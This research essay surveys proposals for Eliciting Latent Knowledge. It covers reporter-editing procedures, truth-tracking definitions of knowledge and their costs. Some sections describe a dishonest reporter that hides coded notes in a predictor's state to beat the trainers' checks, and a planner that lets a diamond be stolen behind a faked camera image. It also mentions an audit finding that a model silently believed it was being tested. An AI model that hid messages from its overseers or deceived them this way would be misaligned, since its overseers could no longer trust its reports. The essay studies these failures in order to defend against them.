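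But the predictor can also reason backward from effects to causes. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, and the grass is wet on 90 percent of rainy days and 10 percent of dry ones. The probability of rain is then 69 percent if the grass is wet and about 3 percent if it's dry. If somebody edits a program's grass variable from "dry" to "wet", its estimate for rain should jump from 3 to 69 percent. Pouring water on real grass doesn't make it rain, so the program fails the test for a physical match even though its model of the weather is correct.

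Whether a program fails can depend on how it calculates. A program that samples from a causal Bayes net by choosing causes first and then their effects has the same causal structure as the thing it models. Running Markov chain Monte Carlo on the same net loses that structure, because the program repeatedly adjusts each variable based on the others, including causes based on their effects. The SmartVault's predictor must do some reasoning from effects to causes, since it must infer from the video what is in the room.

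### Intervening on beliefs

Demski concludes that the trainers need to know what the predictor *believes* would happen under an intervention, which is different from what happens when they interfere with its calculation. This leads back to the original difficulty of translating its beliefs. Proposal 1.2 tries to get around it by having the reporter make the changes, under three rules:

1. The reporter must be able to answer questions about the predictor's calculation and also to modify the predictor so that it reasons as if a specified intervention had occurred.
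2. When the reporter answers a question, nobody tells it which intervention has taken place or what other questions it has answered. It has to work from the predictor alone.
3. The trainers compare the reporter's account with what the human model implies, both in ordinary training examples and under random interventions.

The third rule relies on a human model that the predictor is supposed to surpass. Demski accepts this because the trainers have no ground truth and the plausibility of a reporter's story is still some evidence about the reporter.

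The Alignment Research Center describes the version that won a prize as a procedure:

1. Take an example from the data and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question and a different answer to it, either at random or at the person's suggestion.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Rerun everything in the predictor's calculation that is downstream of the change.
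5. Question the reporter afresh about the new state, and have a person judge whether its answers are plausible.

The procedure makes most sense if the predictor is a Bayes net, where an intervention on one variable has well-defined effects on the others. It is less clear how to find the right change in an arbitrary network. Suggestions in the discussion under Hudson's distillation included having the reporter propose changes and searching through the predictor's possible states. The procedure could also serve as an audit at the end of training, but a failure would only give the trainers a reason to start over.

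Hudson uses the SmartVault to explain how the procedure could catch a human simulator. In the original scene, the diamond is clearly safe. A person then asks for a version in which a thief has taken the diamond but the predicted video stays the same. A simple human simulator can't produce this, because its answers depend on the video and it would report a theft only if the video changed.

A more sophisticated simulator might model the predictor well enough to make the right change. But it has no memory of the request when it answers questions about the new state. The video looks normal, so the simulator works out what a person watching it would believe and answers that the diamond is safe. The person who specified the theft knows this is wrong.

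In ARC's earlier rounds, the trainers could stage only thefts that people understood. When they edit the predictor's beliefs instead, the person knows that the diamond is gone however complicated the theft is, provided that the edit really does represent a theft.

### Two counterexamples

Both of ARC's counterexamples concern the edit. In the first, the location of a fact within the predictor's state can vary. For example, the predictor might keep a list of claims about the world in some internal language, and each claim's position might depend on what the predictor detected first or on unimportant details. An honest reporter would then have to search the predictor's whole state for each answer. The trainers would have no fixed set of variables to change when they wanted to move the diamond, and the smallest change that altered the answer might not represent a theft. Hudson concludes that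 the procedure might be too complex to carry out.

The second counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor's state, which ARC calls the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human as usual. If somebody has altered the signal, the reporter interprets the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose that a thief has taken the diamond", and simulates a human who sees the video and has been asked to suppose this.

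Writing such a note takes a much smaller change than giving the predictor a realistic belief in a theft, so a search for the smallest change will produce the note. The later answers will also look plausible, since they come from a simulation of a person who knows about the supposed theft. The trainers lose their advantage because they no longer know anything that the reporter doesn't.

### Attempts at repair

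Demski had already found this weakness in proposal 1.2. He pointed out that the dishonest reporter reads the same place for every question, which is suspicious because an honest one would look in different places for different facts. He asked whether this difference could help repair the proposal. Hudson doubts that penalizing the reporter for always reading one place would work, because it could put its notes in different places or spread them throughout the predictor.

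The trainers could also add noise, making small random changes throughout the edited predictor, enough to garble a note without affecting the prediction. They would repeat this many times and penalise a reporter whose answers changed more often than when noise was added to an unedited example. But the reporter could copy its note many times, so that some of it always survived. The honest reporter might even do worse than one using a note, because noise could change the facts it reads, while a note could describe the state before the noise.

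A penalty on the size of edits makes things worse if used alone, because it favours short notes over real changes. It may also fail to stop a reporter from making a larger change than necessary. Hudson describes a reporter that alters the video so that a simulated human would notice the theft. If this makes the reporter's later answers much more convincing, the gain could outweigh the penalty for the larger edit.

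Noise and a size limit work better together. A note that survives noise has to be spread across many places, and the size limit penalises edits that change many places. This would catch the reporter if a genuine edit needed fewer changes than a robust note. But if the predictor's facts are spread throughout its state, as in the first counterexample, the genuine edit could need more changes than the note.

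Hudson also considers training several reporters independently and having one make the edit while another answers the questions. The second reporter would not know the first one's code. If the answers were wrong, at least one reporter would be a human simulator, and the trainers would penalise both. Over many pairings, honest reporters should be penalised less than human simulators. The method fails if the reporters settle on similar codes or learn to decode each other's, and nobody has shown how to rule this out.

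Hudson thinks compression is the most promising of the other ideas in ARC's contest to combine with this one. One reporter would edit the full predictor, a separate model would compress the edited state, and a second reporter would answer from the compressed version. The compressor would try to keep only what was needed to answer questions, discarding any note from the first reporter. However, the trainers would not know which reporter was at fault when the answers were wrong, so they would have to penalise the two together. Training would then reward them as a single system for getting messages through. Hudson thinks compression would make this harder, but the first reporter could still hide its note in changes that affect the prediction, which the compressor might have to keep.

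## Knowledge as a correlation with the truth

Demski's second group of proposals starts from the meaning of "knowledge". ARC wants a reporter that reveals what the predictor knows, but Demski complains that ARC never precisely defines knowledge in its report, although the problem depends on it. When Demski returned to the subject in a follow-up post, Paul Christiano pointed him to an appendix of the report that he had missed.

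In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues list features that together make it hard to deny that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, though they don't define knowledge. The question must be about something in the real world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with that thing, and this correlation must be what lowers the model's loss. On the input in question, the model's output must also get a lower loss than it would if the bad answer were correct.

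These criteria are enough for ARC's game, because every proposal so far has failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. Christiano expects the borderline cases to matter more to people trying to prove ELK impossible. Demski wants a definition because a good one might lead fairly directly to a method.

### Nozick's four conditions

Demski borrows his definition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought of knowledge as belief that tracks the truth. A person S knows a claim p if and only if:

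1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe it.
4. If p were true, S would believe it.

A guard who believes the diamond is safe whatever happens fails the third condition. He is right on most nights, but he never knows the diamond is safe, because he would believe the same after a theft. A guard who is right tonight, but would have changed his mind if a door had creaked, fails the fourth condition.

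This account depends on how we read "would". Demski thinks Nozick had counterfactuals in mind, and the proposals about editing the predictor's beliefs rely on a similar reading. To test the third condition, we would intervene to make p false and see whether the belief changed. Demski gives an example where this test goes wrong. The predictor sees somebody push the first domino in a long row and knows that nothing will interfere, so surely it knows that the last domino will fall. But if we hold up the last domino, the predictor still expects it to fall, because it has seen only the push. The interventional test therefore implies that the predictor didn't know the last domino would fall, even when we don't intervene.

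Demski therefore reads "would" as a conditional probability: the probability that the predictor expects the last domino to fall, given that it stays up. Suppose somebody pushes the first domino in 500 of 1,000 trials, and the chain stops for some unseen reason in 5 of those. The last domino stays up in 505 trials, and the predictor wrongly expects it to fall in 5 of them, or about 1 percent, so by this measure the predictor tracks the truth very well.

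The same distinction separates causal from evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist judges an action by what would follow from intervening to perform it, while an evidential decision theorist judges it by what performing it would be evidence for. Demski's post makes no decision-theoretic argument, and one can accept his reading without taking a side in that dispute. People who read a barometer want to know how likely a storm is given the needle's position, and it doesn't matter to them that creating a storm by magic wouldn't move the needle.

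### Whether correlation is enough for trust

ARC's trainers can't use two of Nozick's conditions, that p is true and that the predictor believes p. They can't check whether p is true, and they are still trying to find out what the predictor believes. Demski drops both conditions and combines the other two into a correlation. He claims that a high correlation between X and "the reporter says X" is necessary and sufficient for trusting the reporter.

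This is right only if "correlation" takes account of how common X is. Suppose a theft happens once in 1,000 nights, and the reporter announces a theft on 99 percent of the nights when there is one and on 1 percent of the others. It does well on both of Nozick's remaining conditions, yet thefts are so rare that only 9 percent of its announcements are correct. The ordinary correlation coefficient, about 0.3, reflects this. It also shows the problem with a reporter that always answers "safe", which is right on 99.9 percent of nights but gives no information.

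Demski warns that the correlation must hold when the system is in use, not only in training. This requirement brings back most of the difficulty of ELK. The direct translator and the human simulator correlate equally well with the truth on the examples people can label, so no statistic from those examples can distinguish them.

The SmartVault's planner makes this problem worse because it chooses the plan that looks best. Suppose the reporter is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and in each of those plans a thief takes the diamond while the camera shows a convincing fake picture. If a fake picture is slightly steadier than a real one, these plans may get the best ratings. In that case, a planner that searches a million plans will find about a hundred of them and choose one. The reporter is then right about 99.99 percent of the plans the planner considers but wrong about the one it carries out.

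Mathematics raises another problem, because 26 × 37 is 962 in every possible situation, and nothing can correlate with a fact that never varies. We could test multiplication by asking about thousands of products and counting the right answers, but for a single deep theorem it isn't obvious which other statements belong in the sample. The alternative is to allow *logical uncertainty*, which means giving probabilities to claims that logic already settles but the reasoner hasn't worked out. Someone who hasn't done the multiplication might give 962 a 50 percent chance of being correct, and could raise that probability after a reliable reporter says "yes".

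### Meaning as tracking

Demski draws a theory of meaning from the same idea. In *truth-tracking semantics*, a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event is true. He considers the theory broadly inferentialist, because what a belief tracks depends entirely on how the agent uses it. The theory suits Alice when she is trying to understand Bob, because if she knows what his assertions correlate with, she knows what to conclude when he speaks.

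Demski concedes that truth-tracking semantics doesn't match how people usually talk about meaning. When Bob says "it's raining", his words correlate with rain, but also with wet streets and open umbrellas. We would ordinarily say that the sentence means rain, but under truth-tracking semantics it has many meanings of different strengths.

Demski later changed his mind about meaning in general. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski 2023) uses a *teleosemantic* theory of reference. Such theories explain the content of a representation by the function of whatever produces or uses it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). A thing's function is usually understood as what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. In Demski's version, a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. Bob chose his words to match the weather, so they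 are about rain, no matter how well they also predict umbrellas.

This is quite close to ARC's criterion, which is whether a feature of the predictor lowers its loss *because* it correlates with something in the world. The change of mind also barely weakens the 2022 proposals, since Demski still thought it plausible that what matters for ELK is the raw information a state carries, which correlation measures.

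### Conditioning on the predictor's computation

Proposal 2.1 uses truth-tracking to define translation. It starts with a third-person perspective, the shared language of belief that Demski introduced earlier, and formalizes it as a set of events with a probability distribution over them. Some events are things people can ask about, such as "the diamond is in the vault". The others include every step of the predictor's computation and the imperfections of the hardware it runs on. We translate a computation trace, the full record of the predictor's calculation on one input, by conditioning the distribution on that trace and reading off the probability of each event that people can understand.

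Unlike Hudson's example of eight possible worlds, the proposal doesn't require anyone to label the predictor's states first. A high value at some point in the network is just another event, and it means whatever it is evidence for. Demski finds the proposal remarkably plausible if the third-person model is good enough. He values it mainly as a target, because he had almost no idea what a valid translation would be, and it gave him some idea of what he was trying to compute.

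A good enough model may be very hard to get. It would have to capture the training process and the possible external worlds in enough detail to determine how events in the vault correlate with events in the trace. If the predictor describes the world in unfamiliar terms, the model must already include worlds that work that way and assign an accurate probability to "the diamond is in the vault" in each of them. Somebody therefore has to solve an ontology translation problem before anyone can use the model to translate.

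The other difficulty is deciding how much the model should be able to deduce. If it knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, it will report things the predictor never realised. For example, it would deduce how all the dominoes fall from a trace that records only their positions. ELK requires only what the predictor knows, so a less powerful model might be enough, and it would need far less computation. But a model that can deduce too little won't be able to interpret the trace. Demski doesn't know how to specify the right amount of logical uncertainty without adding extra knowledge, or how to build a model with that amount.

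Proposal 2.2 uses the third-person model that people already have, which is their own. To answer a question about X, the reporter computes

P_h(X | trace),

where P_h is the human probability distribution, after perfect inference. The trace includes the observations the predictor received. Demski admits that this is a bit absurd, because it amounts to asking people, with unlimited time and help, to look inside the predictor and see what they can figure out.

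Suppose people give theft a probability of 0.1. A certain signal inside the predictor appears with probability 0.95 if there is a theft and 0.02 if there isn't. When it appears,

P_h(theft | signal) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.113 ≈ 0.84.

When the signal is absent, the probability of theft drops to about 0.006. If false alarms occurred in 20 percent of cases without a theft instead of 2 percent, seeing the signal would raise the probability of theft only to about 0.35.

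### Where the likelihoods would come from

The arithmetic is easy once we have the numbers 0.95 and 0.02. We could try to get them by staging thefts and counting how often the signal appears, but people can stage only thefts they understand. The signal might track theft itself or only whether the picture looks wrong, and either kind of signal would appear in 95 percent of clumsy thefts. In a theft hidden by a fake picture, a signal that tracks how the picture looks would appear no more often than on an ordinary night, so it would not be evidence for or against theft. The likelihoods therefore have the same ambiguity that the human simulator created for the reporter.

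Counting is also less reliable when there are many signals to choose from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Similarly, if we test a million quantities inside a predictor and each has a one in a thousand chance of matching "theft" by luck, about a thousand will match. Méloux and colleagues point out that several standard tools, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate inferred from computation traces, stating its uncertainty,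 and testing it against rival hypotheses. Proposal 2.2 has much the same form but assumes that the statistics are already correct.

Labels are not strictly necessary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons in open-weight language models by looking at what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, Shone and Dunlap could measure how often the neurons were right because people can recognise harmful text when they read it, whereas nobody could measure this for a theft that no human can detect.

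Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also worked without labels. They trained one model to describe a language model's internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. However, the training explicitly rewards descriptions only for letting the other model recover the state, not for being faithful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team sees a growing need to improve and test methods that inspect a model's internal activations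 directly. This is because models are doing more of their thinking without putting it into words, so people who read only the outputs and written reasoning may miss problems.

In its later work on ELK, ARC has looked for the *reason* behind particular correlations in a model's output, starting with gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life. This addresses the weak point in the vault example, where two signals can have the same correlation with theft in training for different reasons. If we knew the reasons, we would know which signal to rely on when the picture is fake.

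### Whether any trustworthy reporter could do better

Despite its absurdity, Demski argues that proposal 2.2 gives the best reporter anyone could have grounds to trust. The argument has four steps:

1. P_h(X | trace) is what people would conclude about X if they could think about the trace for as long as they liked.
2. If such people expected a rival reporter to do better, they would already have taken its answers into account.
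3. So if a rival does in fact do better, people would not expect it to, however long they thought.
4. People can't rationally trust a reporter over their own best judgement if no amount of thought would lead them to prefer it.

Step 2 is the most secure because a theorem supports it. Suppose we penalise a reporter by the square of the difference between the probability it gives and the truth, counting a theft as 1 and no theft as 0. Under the human distribution, no function of the trace has a lower expected penalty than P_h(X | trace). For instance, if the signal appears and a rival reporter answers 0.95 instead of 0.84, the expected penalty is about 0.146 for the rival and 0.134 for proposal 2.2. The theorem assumes that the rival has no extra information. If the rival learned something from labelled examples, P_h must also take those examples into account.

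Step 1 is much less secure. It assumes that people have a coherent probability distribution and that thinking longer would bring out its consequences rather than mislead them. It also relies again on the realizability assumption, this time about people, because even perfect inference cannot make up for a missing hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If the overseers gave germs a probability of exactly zero, no trace could raise it.

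Step 3 follows from the first two. Demski describes a rival that beats P_h as "getting lucky" from the human point of view. But it might be lucky only in that sense, since it could be right every time for a reason that people are unable to consider, and the diamond would be just as safe.

Whether step 4 holds depends on which people we mean. People with unlimited time would have no reason to prefer the rival. Actual people can't compute P_h, so they have to choose between the rival and their own limited judgement. If the rival has a good record on cases they can check, that may be a reason to prefer it.

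The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because the best trustworthy reporter could still be a poor one. It might assign theft a probability of 0.1 every night because nobody could ever justify a likelihood for any signal. Demski answers that a counterexample would then have to be philosophically borderline, a case where the predictor "knows" something but there is no argument that its knowledge correlates with the truth. ARC's criteria give this some support. If a feature lowers the predictor's loss because it correlates with theft, such an argument exists, and people with unlimited time and the right concepts should find it. Demski admits that this is little comfort to anyone who doesn't much trust human reasoning. He would rather have a correct theory of how to extract knowledge, which people would recognise on reflection as agreeing with P_h.

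### What it would cost to compute

ARC's contest rules asked for proposals that work even if the correct translation is arbitrarily complex. In his follow-up post, Demski argues that ELK would be intractable if the translation could be that complex, so somebody has to show that it can't be. He tries to do so by narrowing what counts as knowledge.

Proposal 2.1 uses the broadest definition of knowledge, under which the predictor knows anything we could infer from its state. The reporter might need arbitrarily detailed simulations to find every correlation between that state and the truth, and it would know far more than the predictor does.

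A narrower definition counts only what is computationally accessible. If you own a book that explains a fast sorting algorithm, then in a practical sense you know how to write the algorithm, because you can look it up. If the book is encrypted and you don't have the key, you don't. Demski makes this precise with *L-knowledge*. The predictor has L-knowledge of a fact if some program can work the fact out from the trace, and

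K + log T < L,

where K is the program's length and T is its running time. In Hudson's example, a program of length 6 that takes 8 units of time scores 6 + 3 = 9, using logarithms to base 2. The program must also state whether it can answer in the situation at hand, and whenever it claims that it can, it must be right. Otherwise a one-line program that always printed "yes" would count as knowledge half the time. Demski sees that a program could still cheat by recognising a single situation and printing the stored answer. The definition also excludes a translation that is right 95 percent of the time.

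A definition of knowledge is a safety problem only if it counts too little as knowledge. Suppose the SmartVault launches itself into space with the diamond inside, without any sensor revealing it. Its plan relies on facts that its overseers don't know. Demski conjectures that whenever a plan depends on a fact like this, the system has L-knowledge of the fact for some fairly low L. If he is right, a reporter that revealed all such knowledge would protect people from plans that exploit what they don't know. He does not prove the conjecture, and even a short, fast translation could be very hard to find.

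Demski's narrowest definition requires the predictor to know what it knows. Someone who believes that water is made of tiny demons, but whose predictions all agree with chemistry, has the chemical knowledge without being aware of it. Deceiving people seems to require awareness, so a weaker form of ELK that elicits only what the predictor knows it knows might be enough to prevent deception, and might also make the translation easier to find. Demski had no idea how to formalise this definition.

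Christiano replied that ARC had not meant the translator to be arbitrarily complex *relative to the predictor*. A translator might always need, say, 0.1 percent as much computation as the predictor. It would grow without limit as predictors grew, but training the two together would never be much harder than training the predictor alone. He saw some hope of a bound like this, with an added term for the complexity of the human's model, if knowledge is only what the predictor uses to lower its loss.

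Hudson doubts this because the predictor may represent where the diamond and the vault's walls are without ever computing whether the diamond is inside the walls. The reporter would have to do that step itself, and other questions could require much longer calculations, with no limit on their length or number. Hudson also objects to ARC's idea of knowledge. Once the predictor expects a screen in front of the camera, what happens behind the screen no longer affects the video or the loss. By ARC's standard, the predictor would then not know whether the diamond was there, although this is what people want to ask.

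ARC partly answers this in another appendix, where Christiano and colleagues say they mainly want to know whether the video looks normal for the normal reasons. The screen affects the video, so the predictor has to use that fact, and a reporter that revealed the screen would give people enough reason to reject the plan. The definition then works for the vault, but ARC's goal is narrower than Demski's.

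Hudson does think there is a limit to the work needed to answer any one question. We can break the question into simpler ones until the predictor's state answers them directly, then add up the work in all the steps. A short list of questions might be enough for the vault. But training must still pick out the honest reporter, and Hudson argues, building on work by Leo Gao, that this is impossible without looking at the predictor. Two predictors could forecast the same video even if only one has worked out that a thief is behind the picture. A reporter that is honest about the ignorant predictor might be a human simulator for the other. A commenter doubted this, expecting a reporter moved to a different predictor to produce nonsense. If Hudson is right, the argument rules out many proposals in ARC's contest, but not proposal 2.2, whose answers depend on the predictor's trace by definition.
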